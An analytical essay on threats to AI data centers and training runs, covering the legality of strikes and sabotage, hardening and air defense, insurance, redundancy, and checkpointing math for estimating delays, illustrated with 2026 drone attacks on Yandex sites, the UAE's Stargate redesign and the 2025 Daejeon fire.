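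A missile strike on an AI training campus would be a use of force even if a private company owned it. A strike that destroyed a large campus would very probably be an armed attack. If the campus were abroad, the host country would be the clearest victim. An attack on Stargate UAE, for example, would be an attack on the UAE, and the United States could normally use force in the UAE's defense only if the UAE asked for help.

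The Tallinn Manual assesses cyber sabotage by comparing its effects with those of a physical attack. Malware that burned out transformers or thousands of chips would probably be a use of force. Some of the manual's experts thought Stuxnet's damage to Iranian centrifuges even amounted to an armed attack. Stopping the cooling for ten hours without damaging anything, or quietly slowing a training run by 2 percent, is much harder to classify. France has said that a cyber operation without physical effects could count as force, but many states have not taken a clear position.

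Sabotage below that threshold can still be illegal. International law forbids states from coercing one another on matters each may decide for itself, and many governments also regard harmful cyber operations on their territory as violations of sovereignty. A state may sometimes respond to another's illegal act with measures that would otherwise be unlawful. But no general rule of international law currently forbids training a powerful model, so a rival's training run would not normally justify such measures.

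### Self-defense against a future AI

Some strategists propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. A state that carried out such a threat by force would probably claim self-defense against what the finished AI might do. Many governments accept that a state may use force just before an attack arrives. The traditional standard for doing so comes from the *Caroline* affair, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

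A training run fits this standard poorly. The rival may not have decided to attack anyone, and the model may never be able to do what its opponents fear. Israel cited future danger to justify its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. In 2004 a UN panel accepted self-defense against imminent attacks but said states should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

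The best argument for acting earlier is that a finished superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces within hours, which might leave the rival no chance to defend itself once an attack was imminent in the ordinary sense. Going to the Security Council would be futile, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions. Some lawyers and governments, including Britain's, already consider not only timing but also the probability and scale of an attack and whether there will be a later opportunity to stop it. State practice may also be becoming more permissive. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and although many international lawyers called the strikes illegal, the Security Council did not condemn them.

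Even the broader standard allows force only to prevent an attack, and building a capability is not the same as planning to use it. Otherwise the United States could have lawfully bombed the Soviet nuclear program in the 1940s, or the Chinese one in the 1960s. The attacker would also struggle to show that a particular training run is the last chance to act. If the owner can resume from a checkpoint at another site, a strike only delays the danger, and the attacker would need to strike again. The claim of self-defense would be much stronger if a government had announced that it would use the finished system to disarm its rivals, because the announcement would be direct evidence that it intended to attack.

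## Hardening and air defense

Legal rules did not keep Iran, Russia or Ukraine from striking data centers in 2026, and governments and owners within range of drones are now turning to hardening, which makes sites more difficult to hit or damage. Some strategists worry that hardened AI campuses could upset deterrence between great powers, but for an owner in Abu Dhabi or Vladimir, protecting the site from attack is the more immediate problem. Concrete, nets and guns work fairly well against fragments and small numbers of drones, much less well against a massed attack, and hardly at all against a ballistic missile.

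### Concrete, nets and spacing

Thick reinforced concrete, like that shielding Ukraine's transformers, should stop fragments and most attack drones, but most data halls have light roofs over wide floors. A concrete slab 400 millimeters thick weighs nearly a tonne per square meter, so one covering a 10,000-square-meter roof would weigh about 9,600 tonnes. Engineers can design a new building for that weight, but adding it to an existing one means rebuilding the columns and foundations.

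In *Хоть под землю провались* ("Sink into the ground if you must"), Konik (2026) praises a Belarusian data center that opened in 2016 with walls and roof slabs at least 400 millimeters thick, and compares it to a bunker. The walls are weaker than this comparison suggests, because they are made of aerated concrete, a light insulating material common in houses. The reinforced roof would probably resist a drone much better than the walls.

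Freestanding blast walls protect transformers and chillers from explosions at ground level but not from attacks from above. Nets and metal cages are a cheaper way to provide that overhead protection. They are meant to catch a drone, or set off its warhead, a few meters short of the equipment. Air passes through them, so they suit cooling equipment that an owner can't enclose in concrete.

Russian companies were building cages around oil refineries by late 2025, after Ukrainian drones had hit at least 19 refineries, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* (2025). *In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab* (Prokopenko, 2026) describes how metal cables over a distillation column stopped a drone at one refinery. But the oil company Rosneft admitted in a leaked document that many such defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris, according to The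 Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. A heavy drone can also tear a hole in a net that the next drone can fly through.

Spacing limits what a single hit can disable. Suppose a campus has ten cooling plants and needs nine of them at full load. It can still meet full load after losing one, but losing three leaves it with seven-ninths of the cooling it needs. If the ten plants stand side by side, one fire could disable several. Spreading them out requires more land, pipes and cable. Each plant also needs its own power feed and controls, or a single fault could stop them all, as one stopped the chillers at CME's data center.

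### What cannot go underground

Rock or deep soil protects chips better than any practical roof. Reuters notes that data centers already operate in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. These sites are far smaller than the largest AI campuses, and heat is the main obstacle to building underground at that scale.

If air carries the heat out, the flow it takes is

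airflow = P / (ρ × c × ΔT)

where P is the heat in watts, ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter), c is its specific heat (about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree), and ΔT is how much the air warms on its way through. For 100 MW and a 10 °C rise, the answer is about 8,300 cubic meters per second. At a brisk 10 meters per second, that needs an intake of about 830 square meters, roughly three tennis courts, and an exhaust of the same size. A gigawatt campus would need ten times as much. Openings that large are hard to protect, and they can let in smoke, which was the danger at Yandex's air-cooled halls.

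Water carries the same heat in far less space than air. About 2.4 cubic meters of water per second can remove 100 MW of heat, and that flow fits through a pipe a little over a meter wide. Designers can therefore bury the chips and pump the heat up to coolers on the surface, but the coolers have to stay in the open. A site beside cold, deep water can operate without these coolers. A data center in a former mine at Lefdal, Norway, uses water from a fjord.

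The power supply is similarly difficult to harden. High-voltage lines run on pylons unless the owner pays several times as much to bury them. Transformers also give off heat, and generators need air, an exhaust and regular fuel deliveries.

An attacker who can't reach buried chips can still burn the coolers and transformers above them. The campus would then lose capacity for weeks or months but keep its scarcest hardware. Burying the chips would greatly help a Russian company that can't legally replace its Nvidia chips. It would be less useful to a developer racing its rivals, because the training run would stop either way.

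Attackers do target exposed equipment of this kind. Small substations accounted for 58 percent of verified Russian strikes on Ukraine's energy system between October 2025 and April 2026, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to researchers' mapping reported in Internazionale's *Russian drones swarm smaller Ukrainian power stations, data shows* (2026).

### Jammers, guns and interceptors

Electronic jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals or the radio link to a drone's pilot. It does little against a drone that steers by an onboard camera or is controlled through a fiber-optic cable. A drone that loses its satellite signal can carry on by estimating its position from its own movements, though it gradually drifts off course. That drift might make it miss a single transformer, but a campus a kilometer or more across has many other things it could hit.

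Electronic defenses can also be expensive for nearby businesses. Russian authorities shut off mobile internet to interfere with drones' navigation, and five days of shutdowns in March 2026 cost Moscow businesses 3 to 5 billion rubles (roughly $40 million to $60 million), according to a newspaper estimate that Prokopenko cites.

Guns are cheap to fire but have a short range. A Shahed-type drone, the Iranian design that Russia also builds, flies at about 185 kilometers an hour, so it covers its last kilometer in about 20 seconds. Jet-powered drones leave gunners even less time. Even if gunners hit a drone that close, the wreckage and warhead may still land on the site.

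Interceptor drones and missiles can stop an attacker farther out. They need radar that can detect low-flying targets, trained crews and a steady supply of ammunition. Only a few expensive systems, such as the American Patriot, can hit a ballistic missile.

### How many drones get through

If n drones attack and the defense stops each one independently with probability p, an average of n × (1 − p) drones get through, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − pⁿ. With 50 drones and a 90 percent chance of stopping each, five get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 percent.

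| Chance of stopping each drone | 50 drones: average through | 50 drones: chance of at least one | 200 drones: average through | 200 drones: chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 99.5% | 20 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39.5% | 2 | 86.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.2 | 18.1% |

If one layer of defense stops 90 percent of drones, adding a second that also stops 90 percent would raise the total to 99 percent, but only if the two layers fail independently. Two layers that depend on the same radar will both miss a drone that flies below its view. Ammunition also limits how many drones a site can stop. Against 50 drones, a site with 20 interceptors, each with a 90 percent chance of a hit, would stop about 18 and let about 32 through.

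Linked failures can also make it more likely than the formula suggests that no drone gets through on a given night. In the extreme case, a defense might stop all 50 drones on nine nights out of ten and none on the tenth. An average of five drones a night would still get through, but the chance of any getting through on a given night would be only 10 percent.

A drone that gets past air defenses does not always do serious damage. If concrete and cages stopped four in five of the drones that reached the site, the average number of damaging hits would fall from five to one, and the chance of at least one damaging hit would fall to 64 percent. Hardening and air defense therefore work much better together than alone.

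Wartime interception claims are hard to use here because they usually leave out the misses. In late October 2026, the Russian state outlet RT (2026) reported that air defenses had shot down 531 Ukrainian drones in one night. If that was 90 percent of the total, 59 others got through. Meduza's *Why are Moscow’s air defenses struggling to stop drone attacks?* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones broke through Moscow's air defenses, the heaviest in Russia, on June 16 and again on June 18, knocking out both primary distillation units at the city's oil refinery.

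### What drones and interceptors cost

The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that a Shahed-type drone costs about $35,000. The latest Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and crews often fire two at one target. Stopping 50 drones that way would cost $400 million, compared with $1.75 million for the drones. By early 2026 Ukrainian companies were selling small interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each, so even two or three per target would cost less than the drone they destroy.

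Interceptor prices matter less to the owner of an AI campus than to an army defending a whole country, since even a $4 million Patriot missile costs little compared with a hall full of AI chips. Supply is a tighter limit than price. The manufacturer delivered only about 600 of these missiles in 2025, while Russia launched more than 27,000 Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and March 2026, according to Ukrainian figures in Internazionale. Armies will also want the missiles for cities, air bases and power stations, and a private data center may be a low priority.

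### The redesign of the UAE's campus

The most ambitious plan to protect AI data centers is in the United Arab Emirates. The UAE had intended to put 5 gigawatts of capacity on one campus in Abu Dhabi. After Iran's attacks, officials began revising the project, which will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters.

The first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, is due to stay in place, with some added protection against air attack. Later phases would probably be built elsewhere. Officials are considering building some data centers underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and it probably also includes blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Stan (2026), in *The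 UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, observes that these protections are more typical of military engineering than of the data center industry.

Dispersal limits the loss from any one attack. If the 5 gigawatts were split equally among ten sites, destroying one would remove 10 percent of the capacity, although the other nine would help only if they could take over its work. But dispersal also spreads air defenses thinner. Suppose the UAE had 100 interceptors, each with a 90 percent chance of a hit, and Iran sent 50 drones. At a single campus, the defenders could fire two interceptors at each drone, and an average of 0.5 drones would get through. With ten interceptors at each of ten sites, Iran could send all 50 drones to one site, and about 41 would get through. Dispersal would therefore make the UAE much less likely to lose the whole project, even though losing a whole site would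 become much more likely.

The country's geography complicates the underground plans. Its mountains are in the north and northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Ras Al Khaimah is closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so defenders there would have less warning. Summer temperatures also pass 40 °C, too hot for dry coolers alone, so the sites would need chillers or cooling towers on the surface, where drones could hit them.

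This may not be a firm plan. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final design, or how it would affect the cost and schedule. G42, which leads the project, said that work was going as planned and that the details were under continuous review. The country seems to be considering similar designs elsewhere, as *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that Dubai's new airport may also have underground parts.

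### Yandex's defenses and Russia's response

The Yandex data centers that Ukraine hit in October had only light protection. Videos of the attacks show small-arms fire aimed at the drones, probably from mobile teams or automatic turrets, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia’s biggest data centers* (2026). At Sasovo, satellite images indicate that the wing housing the data center burned down completely.

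Pro-war commentators accused Yandex of inaction and even sabotage. Meduza rejects this, pointing out that officials and the military had discussed protection with businesses before the strikes. In its view, Russia lacks the resources for layered air defense anywhere except Moscow, and guns at individual sites can't repel a massed attack. None of the three sites was in the Moscow region. The refinery strikes in June suggest that a site there would have been at lower risk but could still have been hit.

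Russia's digital ministry responded within weeks. On October 12 the minister said that he was working with the defense ministry to protect Yandex's sites, Anadolu's *Rusya, Yandex'in veri merkezlerini korumaya alıyor* reports. By October 25 the ministry had approved guidelines for all data centers, planned or working, whoever owns them. They set up three categories, described in Kommersant's *Минцифры утвердило рекомендации по защите от БПЛА* (2026):

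- K1: damage could disrupt key functions of the state for an hour or more.
- K2: damage could disrupt important regional or industry systems for four hours or more.
- K3: damage would mean serious losses for particular organizations but no wider consequences for the state.

According to Vesti, the guidelines recommend underground or bunker sites for K1 facilities and allow ordinary buildings for the other categories. They also call for nets, jamming, stronger structures and buildings that are harder to see from the air. A supercomputer used only to train AI models might well fall into K3, the lowest category, because losing it would not interrupt anything the state relies on from hour to hour.

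Moskovskaya Perspektiva (2026) reports that the protective structures must keep the server halls, cooling and power intact against blast and fragments. That is a lower standard than surviving a direct hit, so a site could meet it and still burn as Sasovo did. An investment director quoted by Vesti estimated that the measures would add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a site. The same share of the $30 billion Stargate UAE would be $1.5 billion to $3 billion, but the true figure could be well below this because much of that budget goes on chips.

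The plans have since become more ambitious. In November the state telecom company Rostelecom was discussing an underground data center with the mining company Nornickel, according to CNews (2026). BFM (2026) reports that the proposed sites include disused coal pits. The digital ministry said it would prefer data centers to be underground rather than abroad, and promised support, such as cheap loans, by the end of the year, according to Kommersant. On November 25, CNews reported that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a building program in coal regions, starting with Kuzbass and Yakutia.

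Kuzbass is more than 3,000 kilometers from Ukraine, beyond the reach of most of Ukraine's long-range drones, although Ukraine has hit a Siberian air base at a similar distance with drones launched from trucks. Building new data centers there would not protect Russia's existing ones, which are concentrated around Moscow and St. Petersburg.

### Security levels designed against theft

American work on protecting AI developers focused first on espionage rather than drone attacks. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, defines five security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft. A summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says the report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced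 states. The highest level, SL5, is for systems that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

SL5 would also help against some kinds of sabotage. Employee checks, locked-down hardware and isolated networks obstruct insiders who want to delete checkpoints as well as those who want to copy weights. Secrecy can also make sabotage harder. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart points out that leaked algorithmic secrets expose a company to better-informed sabotage. But keeping weights secure does not protect a site's electrical transformers from fire.

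Two later RAND projects stay close to the original purpose. One extends the levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient, and lists 44 ways someone might gain unauthorized access to them. The other, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes sites with strict partitions and one-way data links for running finished models. It aims to keep information secret and unaltered, which is a different goal from keeping the site running. Tight restrictions on entry could even slow repairs after an attack.

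Work on SL5 has moved further toward the physical site. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements for AI data centers to reach that level. Its 43 controls concentrate on facilities, hardware and staff, because companies must plan those years ahead to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard builds on a US government catalog of security controls that covers emergency power and fire protection, among other things, but not air defense. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* addresses the problem most explicitly, proposing a national program against "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage" that includes the security of facilities.

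A company can meet most of these levels' requirements on its own property, but stopping 50 drones takes radar, weapons and legal powers that normally belong to a government.

### Who pays and who defends

Russia has left much of the cost of drone defense to companies. They spent about 100 billion rubles (a little over $1 billion) on it in 2024 and probably twice that in 2025, according to figures cited by Prokopenko. The finance ministry refused to let them deduct this spending from their taxes. They also have no access to military air defense systems, which helps explain their use of nets and cables. A decree that Putin signed in August 2026 allows the government to take temporary control of critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it adequately, The Record reports.

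Insurance has covered little of the damage. Prokopenko estimates disclosed payouts to large Russian businesses for drone damage at about 1 billion rubles in 2025, less than the cost of one average fire at a major refinery. Russia's Supreme Court ruled that year that insurers could not automatically refuse claims by citing war, because Russia had never officially declared one. Insurers responded by moving drone damage from standard policies into separate, more expensive ones.

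Some of the risk has passed to customers. Two days after the first strike, Yandex added drone attacks to the events that free it from liability under its user agreement, according to Konik. Large customers can demand protection. In July the Russian insurer VSK asked for drone resistance when choosing a data center, CNews reports.

War insurance has become more expensive in the Gulf. Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that neither Amazon nor its rivals can reasonably promise customers that the disruption will not happen again.

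The United States and Britain have public schemes that share or reinsure losses from terrorism, but they are poorly suited to attacks by foreign states. The American scheme, created after the September 11 attacks, generally covers property only inside the United States, so it would not cover an American company's campus in Abu Dhabi. The Treasury must also certify that the attack was terrorism, which requires an intent to coerce the public or the government. Secret sabotage intended only to delay a training run might not qualify, even if investigators could prove who did it.

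Official status as critical infrastructure gives data centers limited protection. Britain granted them that status in September 2024, which means government help during a crisis but not air defense. The European Union's NIS2 rules require large data center operators to manage risks to their systems, including physical risks. In the United States, *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* found in 2025 that policymakers mostly treated AI data centers like any others and had set no separate cybersecurity requirements for them.

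American owners also face legal limits on defending themselves. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a guard who shoots one down could be prosecuted. Private jammers are illegal. In December 2025 Congress extended some counter-drone powers to trained state and local police, but not to private guards. Even a heavily hardened campus therefore depends on public agencies to stop a drone in the air.

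The UAE may find these responsibilities easier to settle because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the country's national security adviser.

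## Spare capacity, backups and recovery

Some drones will get past any air defense, so an owner also needs redundancy, a way to carry on after losing equipment or a whole site. Inside a building, this means installing more equipment than the load requires. If a site needs ten chillers, an "N+1" design has eleven and a "2N" design has twenty. A second site can take over the work if the whole building goes down. A copy of the data stored elsewhere lets the owner rebuild even if no second site is ready.

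A data center owner needs spare capacity, backups and a recovery plan, because each covers a different loss. Spare chillers in the same building can burn with the main ones, and a spare site can't restore a file if the only copy was destroyed at the original site.

### How much capacity to keep free

Suppose a company has n equal sites and wants to keep working after losing any k of them. The n − k sites that remain must carry the whole load, so

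average use ≤ (n − k) / n

where average use is the busy share of all the sites' capacity taken together. If demand varies over the day, the busiest hour is the one that counts.

| Number of equal sites | Highest use that survives one loss | Two losses | Three losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 70% |

A company with six sites has to buy 20 percent more capacity than its load needs if it wants to survive losing one site, and 100 percent more if it wants to survive losing three.

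The risk of accidents rarely justifies the larger expense. If each of six sites is out of action on 1 percent of days, independently of the others, three or more will be down together on about one day every 140 years. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker chooses the sites and the dates. Ukraine struck three of Yandex's six sites within four nights.

Spare sites still make an attack harder. If a company can keep running after losing k sites, the attacker has to disable k + 1 of them before crews repair the first. That is a small obstacle for an army with hundreds of drones when repairs take months, but a single spare site may make an attack pointless for a covert saboteur who can expect only one attempt.

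### How Yandex ran out of reserves

Yandex regularly practiced shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the load to the others, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. On the day of the first strike, the company said its main services were working normally, BFM reported. Customers had outages after that strike, but Yandex seems to have absorbed most of the loss.

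After the third strike, Yandex's cloud platform went into emergency mode, which the telecom analyst Eldar Murtazin took to mean that it had "run out of spare capacity". Yandex has not published how busy its sites were, but the capacity rule can be used to estimate how large the shortfall could have been. If the sites were equal in size and 83 percent full, the most that the company's drills could safely allow, the shutdown of Sasovo and Vladimir would have left no capacity for a fifth of the load. If Kaluga had also failed completely, that share would have been two-fifths.

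Yandex told customers to arrange backup capacity with three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud. A week later, Ukrainian drones hit a data center belonging to VK. Most of the Russian sites that Selectel and K2Cloud list are in Moscow and St. Petersburg. Using a competitor's capacity works well after an accident, but in a war the competitor's data centers may be attacked too.

Russia's digital ministry also helped Yandex find reserve sites, and the company moved its key systems there, according to the Russian business site RB.ru. Yandex has since been spreading its cloud over more locations.

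Spare servers could not restore the 2.84 percent of customer data that Yandex permanently lost. Yandex blamed the loss on wrecked equipment and on customers who had no backups on its platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 terabytes. Some of those customers may have had copies elsewhere, so the true loss could be smaller. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Customers previously had to turn these tools on themselves, but Yandex now turns backup on by default for every new virtual machine, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

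### The Daejeon fire

An accidental fire in South Korea shows what happens when most systems have backups but almost none have spare machines. On September 26, 2025, workers were moving UPS batteries at the government's main data center in Daejeon. The agency that runs it had decided to put them in the basement because a 2022 fire at another data center had shown the danger of keeping batteries near servers. Financial News' *BAI* (2026), which covers the state auditors' findings, reports that unregistered subcontractors dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting the power. The auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire.

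The fire destroyed 96 systems in one computer room. It also disrupted the air conditioning, and officials shut down the remaining systems before they could overheat, according to Asia Business Daily's *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems*. Officials first counted 647 stopped systems and later corrected the number to 709, so about six in seven had not burned.

Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems had standby servers ready to take over, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems did. Another center, at Gongju, had not yet opened. The government had planned to run two centers at the same time so that either could take over at once, but Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints* reports that the project was only two-thirds complete at the end of May.

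Data fared much better than services. All but one of the destroyed systems had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The exception was G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working files. Officials described it as a large, slow storage system. It lost 858 terabytes belonging to about 125,000 users. Officials believed that final reports had survived, because staff also filed those in another system (Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*).

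Restoring everything took 95 days:

| Date in 2025 | Systems working again |
|---|---|
| October 2 | 110 of the 647 then counted |
| October 17 | 357 of 709 |
| November 14 | 696 of 709 |
| December 30 | All 709 |

Part of the delay came from poor planning. The agency had set no target times for restoring systems of different importance, so crews began with the worst-damaged rooms. Of the 58 systems that most needed a quick recovery, 12 took more than three weeks. The government has since regraded 15,033 public systems and put 73 in the top class, Financial News (2026) reports. Under the old grades, some important systems ranked low because they had few users.

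The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million, including costs to society. The agency had estimated 59.7 billion won (The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026). After the fire, the National Assembly approved 343.4 billion won, nearly as much as the auditors' damage figure, to improve disaster recovery and gradually move out of the aging Daejeon center (Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*).

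Daejeon lost part of one building. Unlike crews in the Gulf and Kyiv, engineers there could clean and restart the undamaged servers without fear of attack.

### Russia's 10 percent reserve

On November 2, 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree giving private data center owners ten days to reserve 10 percent of their space and capacity for state needs. A government commission decides when to use the reserve. The commission can also permit the use of data centers abroad if the Federal Security Service agrees, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). The commission caps the price owners may charge (Открытые системы's *Частные ЦОДы обязали зарезервировать 10% мощностей для нужд государства* (2026)).

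Under the capacity rule, a country whose data centers are 90 percent full can lose 10 percent of its capacity and still run everything. The Yandex sites made up about 11 percent of Russia's capacity, so the reserve is about large enough for a repeat of October's attacks but not for a much larger campaign. The reserve would mainly help the state, and a business such as a taxi app would probably still have to find its own servers.

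The IT expert Maxim Gorshenin argues in BFM.ru's *«Яндекс» не сможет восстановить почти 3% клиентских данных после атак на ЦОДы* (2026) that reserved capacity does not guarantee that information survives. He is clearly right, since empty racks hold no copies of the data. Reserved capacity would also do little for AI training, because few ordinary data centers have enough AI chips.

### What a developer needs to resume a training run

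A training run can outlive its building if the owner has stored enough of it somewhere else.

| What to store elsewhere | Consequence of losing it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The run has to start again, or go back to an older copy |
| Optimizer state (the running totals behind each adjustment) | Training can continue, but progress may suffer until the totals build up again |
| Training data, and the run's place in it | The model may repeat some data and miss the rest, and engineers can't reproduce the run exactly |
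| Code and settings | Engineers have to rebuild software that took many people months to write |
| Staff knowledge, in people and written logs | The team takes longer to find faults on an unfamiliar cluster |

The weights and optimizer state are small enough to copy often. In a common setup, a checkpoint of both takes 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working copy of the weights, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the optimizer's running totals. A model with two trillion parameters would have a 28-terabyte checkpoint, about a thirtieth of what G-Drive lost. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send it to another continent in about 37 minutes. A developer who sent one every hour would lose less than two hours of work if the campus burned down.

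To protect against insiders, the owner should keep some backups where the training team cannot delete them. The owner should also keep old backups for weeks in case corruption is discovered late.

It is much harder to find enough free, connected chips to load the checkpoint onto. The Korean agency had backups of almost everything but still needed three months to restore all its systems. If an AI developer's second cluster had a different kind of chip, engineers would also have to adapt and test the software.

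### Serving users and training

Inference, or answering users' requests, is easy to spread across sites because each request is separate and a server or a few racks can hold a complete copy of the model. If one site fails, the others can take its requests, though answers may slow down and free users may face tighter limits. But users notice any interruption within seconds.

Training, by contrast, can pause for a day and finish only a day late, but it can't continue on spare servers scattered across twenty cities.

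This difference gives a large developer a reserve that a bank or a taxi company lacks. AI chips are too expensive to leave idle, so developers try to keep them all busy, but they still have some margin under the capacity rule because some of the work can wait. Suppose a developer has six equal sites, with three serving users, two training the next model and one running experiments. If it loses any one site, it can drop the experiments and continue the rest. If it loses three, it can still serve every user, but only by also stopping the training run. It could instead limit paying customers' use to finish the model sooner.

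A government racing for a strategic advantage might well order chips switched from inference to training, but a company that depends on its revenue would find that much harder. The switch works only if the chips suit both jobs, and a site built for inference may lack the network that a large training run needs.

### Training across several sites

A developer can also split one training run between campuses from the start. In 2023 Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers, which exchanged their results at every step. Splitting a run lets a developer use more chips than one site can power, but it does not by itself make the run safer, because losing one campus stops work at all of them until engineers reorganize the run.

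Looser coordination between groups of chips helps more. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, in which each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The researchers tested it on models far smaller than today's frontier systems, so the result may not fully carry over to those systems.

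Exchanging 2 bytes for each of two trillion parameters means sending 4 terabytes. Sending that within one 20-second step takes 1.6 terabits per second. Spreading it over 500 steps reduces this to about 3 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial connection can carry.

If one of four equal campuses fails under such a scheme, the other three can continue at about three-quarters of the original speed. Meta's engineers already do something similar within a cluster, where a failed GPU stops only its own group. The benefit depends on how evenly the developer has divided the chips. If one campus has 70 percent of them, losing it cuts the run to less than a third of its original speed.

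The campuses also need to be far apart, with separate power supplies. Amazon's customers in Bahrain lost data they had stored only in that region, even though it had three zones. Distance does not protect against harmful code, which a developer might install at every campus in the same update.

### More copies, more chances of theft

Operators must guard every extra copy of a model. If a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site, and the sites' risks are independent, keeping copies at five sites raises the yearly chance of a theft to nearly 10 percent.

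Encrypting backups removes much of the risk from theft. A thief who takes an encrypted checkpoint gets nothing useful without the key, which the owner can keep elsewhere or split among several people. The owner has to protect the key from sabotage too, because losing it would make every encrypted copy useless.

Encrypting the files gives much less protection at a second site that is training or serving the model, because the chips there normally work with unencrypted weights. Such a site needs the same guards, staff checks and isolated networks as the first. An encrypted backup is therefore much cheaper and safer, but only a working second site lets a developer continue without finding new chips.

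The connection between sites is another weakness. One defense against theft is to limit how fast data can leave a building, so that copying out the weights would take months. But a connection that can send a 28-terabyte checkpoint in 37 minutes could send the 4 terabytes of working weights in just over five. The owner can reduce the danger by restricting the connection to the backup site and encrypting everything before it leaves, though an intruder who controls the encrypting machines could still get around both measures.

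## How much delay sabotage of a training run could impose

The delay sabotage would impose on a training run depends on how much work the attack destroys, how long the developer waits for chips, and how much slower the replacement cluster is. Under reasonable assumptions, a single attack could delay a run by anything from a few hours to most of a year. The delay to a country's AI progress would usually be much shorter than the delay to the run.

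### Work lost since the last checkpoint

Saving checkpoints often takes time away from training, but saving them rarely means repeating more work after each failure. If δ is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M is the average time between failures and T is the interval between checkpoints, the share of time lost is roughly

share lost = δ / T + T / (2M)

Here δ / T is the time spent saving, and T / (2M) is the repeated work, because a failure comes on average halfway through an interval. The loss is smallest when

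T = √(2δM)

*SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, credits Young (1974) and Daly (2006) with a rule for how often to save a training run's progress. If saving takes 2 minutes and something fails every 3 hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 2 × 180), or about 27 minutes. An average failure then delays the run by about 13 minutes of repeated work, plus the time to restart.

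Three hours between breakdowns is realistic for a large cluster. Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 averaged about that and still spent more than 90 percent of its time training. *FFTrainer* (2025) calculates a 91 percent chance that chip failures alone will cause a breakdown within three hours in a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs.

The time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs in a cluster. Meta estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one failure every 18 minutes. If each save took 2 minutes, that cluster would lose almost half its time to saving and repeating work, even with the best interval between saves, so clusters of that size need to save much faster.

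Smaller clusters don't need to save checkpoints as often. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* had a failure every 56 hours and saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours during one stage of training. Over 23 abnormal stops, the operators lost an average of 0.98 hours of work per stop.

An attack that only cuts the power for an hour would delay a large training run by that hour, plus the time to restart and a few minutes of repeated work. The run would lose weeks of work only if the attacker also destroyed the checkpoints.

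### A worked example

Suppose a training run is expected to take 90 days, and an attack wrecks the campus on day 60. The developer gets a cluster half the size of the original working 14 days later.

- With an off-site checkpoint, 30 days of work remain, which take 60 days at half speed. The run ends on day 134, 44 days late.
- Without a checkpoint, the developer has to repeat all 90 days of work, which takes 180 days at half speed. The run ends on day 254, 164 days late.
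- If the developer has the checkpoint but no other chips, and rebuilding the original cluster takes 270 days, the run ends 270 days late.

In general,

delay = w + r / s − (L − d)

where w is the wait for a replacement cluster, r is the work still to do (in days at the original speed), s is the new cluster's speed as a fraction of the old one's, L is the planned length of the run and d is the day of the attack. All the inputs are assumptions, and the answer changes a lot with them:

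| Replacement cluster | Wait | Delay with an off-site checkpoint | Delay without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 3 days | 3 days | 63 days |
| Half size | 14 days | 44 days | 164 days |
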